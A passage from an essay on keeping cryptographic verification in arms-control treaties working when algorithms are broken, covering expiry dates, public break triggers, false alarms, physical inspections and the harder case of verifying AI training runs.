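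This rule would be unsafe where an addition could leak data. If B could demand a second zero-knowledge proof under any system, it could choose one that exposed A's private input. The prover should therefore have a veto over anything that protects its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has a similar exception, allowing technical changes to the annexes by almost the same quick procedure as the test-ban treaty but excluding the rules for challenge inspections and parts of the annex on confidentiality.

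### Dates and triggers

A state can also delay a change by asking for more study. Fixed review dates help only if something happens on them. The test-ban treaty provides for a review of new scientific and technological developments ten years after its entry into force, but it has never entered into force, so the ten years have not begun. Ten years would also be too long for cryptography, since a published attack broke the collision resistance of SHA-1 only six years after the CTBTO adopted SHA-1.

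A stronger rule would make each algorithm expire after, say, five years unless both states renew it. A state that wants to delay replacing an algorithm would then need its rival's consent. Expiry must not end verification, or a state that wants to cheat could wait for it, so the treaty should require more physical inspections until a replacement is working.

The parties could also agree on triggers, which are public events that start a replacement automatically. Anyone should be able to check that a trigger has occurred. For example, a state can't pretend to have factored a challenge number, because others can multiply the primes and compare. For elliptic curves, the parties could derive the points for a series of small challenges by hashing, so that nobody knows the answers in advance, and act when someone publishes an answer. Two different files with the same hash would prove a hash function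 broken, but far too late, so the trigger should be a collision in a version with fewer rounds.

The factoring record that triggers a key's retirement has to be far below the key sizes in use. Weis's 896-bit record in September 2026 would not have triggered a rule to retire 1,024-bit keys when the public record reached 900 bits, although by then many organisations could probably break 1,024-bit keys. For 2,048-bit keys, a threshold of 1,024 bits is more prudent, since by the usual formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one. That margin assumes classical computers and no better algorithm. Public records also exclude any advances an agency keeps secret, so a trigger should only bring an expiry date forward, never postpone it.

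### False alarms and physical inspections

A state that wants to escape inspection might claim that someone has broken the treaty's cryptography and suspend its reports until experts have investigated. To make this tactic useless, the rules should keep every existing duty in place after such a claim and add physical inspections on both sides.

The claimant could also prove that it has a break without revealing its method. For a signature scheme, a neutral panel creates a new key pair, publishes the public key and chooses a random message, and the claimant returns a valid signature. For a hash function, the panel can ask for two files that have the same hash and both begin with a string it has just chosen at random. The files might reveal something about the attack, as Flame's certificate did. Many states with a real break would rather keep it secret than take such a test, but they could still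 use their right to add an algorithm.

Under the test-ban treaty, if a state makes a frivolous or abusive request for an inspection, the Executive Council can make it pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request more. A treaty could penalise false claims that the cryptography has been broken in the same way, but only if the claimant announced the break as fact, because penalising honest doubts would discourage useful warnings. No rule can stop a determined state from leaving. The test-ban treaty lets a state withdraw after six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and six months would at least be long enough to test a claim that the cryptography had failed.

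That treaty requires a physical inspection team to arrive within six days after the Executive Council receives the request, if the Council approves it. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. It does not have to accept more than one inspection at a time, so a treaty that used inspections to replace failed cryptography would need a higher limit.

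The inspectors' own readings may need cryptography too. For data sent during test-ban inspections, Mukhortova compares digital signatures with message authentication codes, which use a key shared by sender and receiver. The codes would be the better choice if a quantum computer caused an emergency, because Shor's algorithm does not break them. Inspectors can also carry their readings home instead of sending them.

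This fallback works well for missile silos because the commitments are sealed envelopes, which no codebreaker can open from a distance. The state writes the status of each silo on a card and seals the cards in 1,000 envelopes under joint guard. The inspectors roll dice to choose 20, open those envelopes and visit those silos. The other 980 envelopes stay closed.

AI training is much harder to check in this way. Inspectors at a data centre can count its chips and read its power meters, but they cannot see what the chips computed last month. If the hash function behind the developer's records has failed, the stored data may not be what the machines processed. An AI treaty could require large training runs to stop until the reserve cryptography is working. A pause would harm both sides greatly, so they would have a strong reason to keep the reserve ready. However, a state that was behind in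 AI might welcome a false alarm that stopped its rival.
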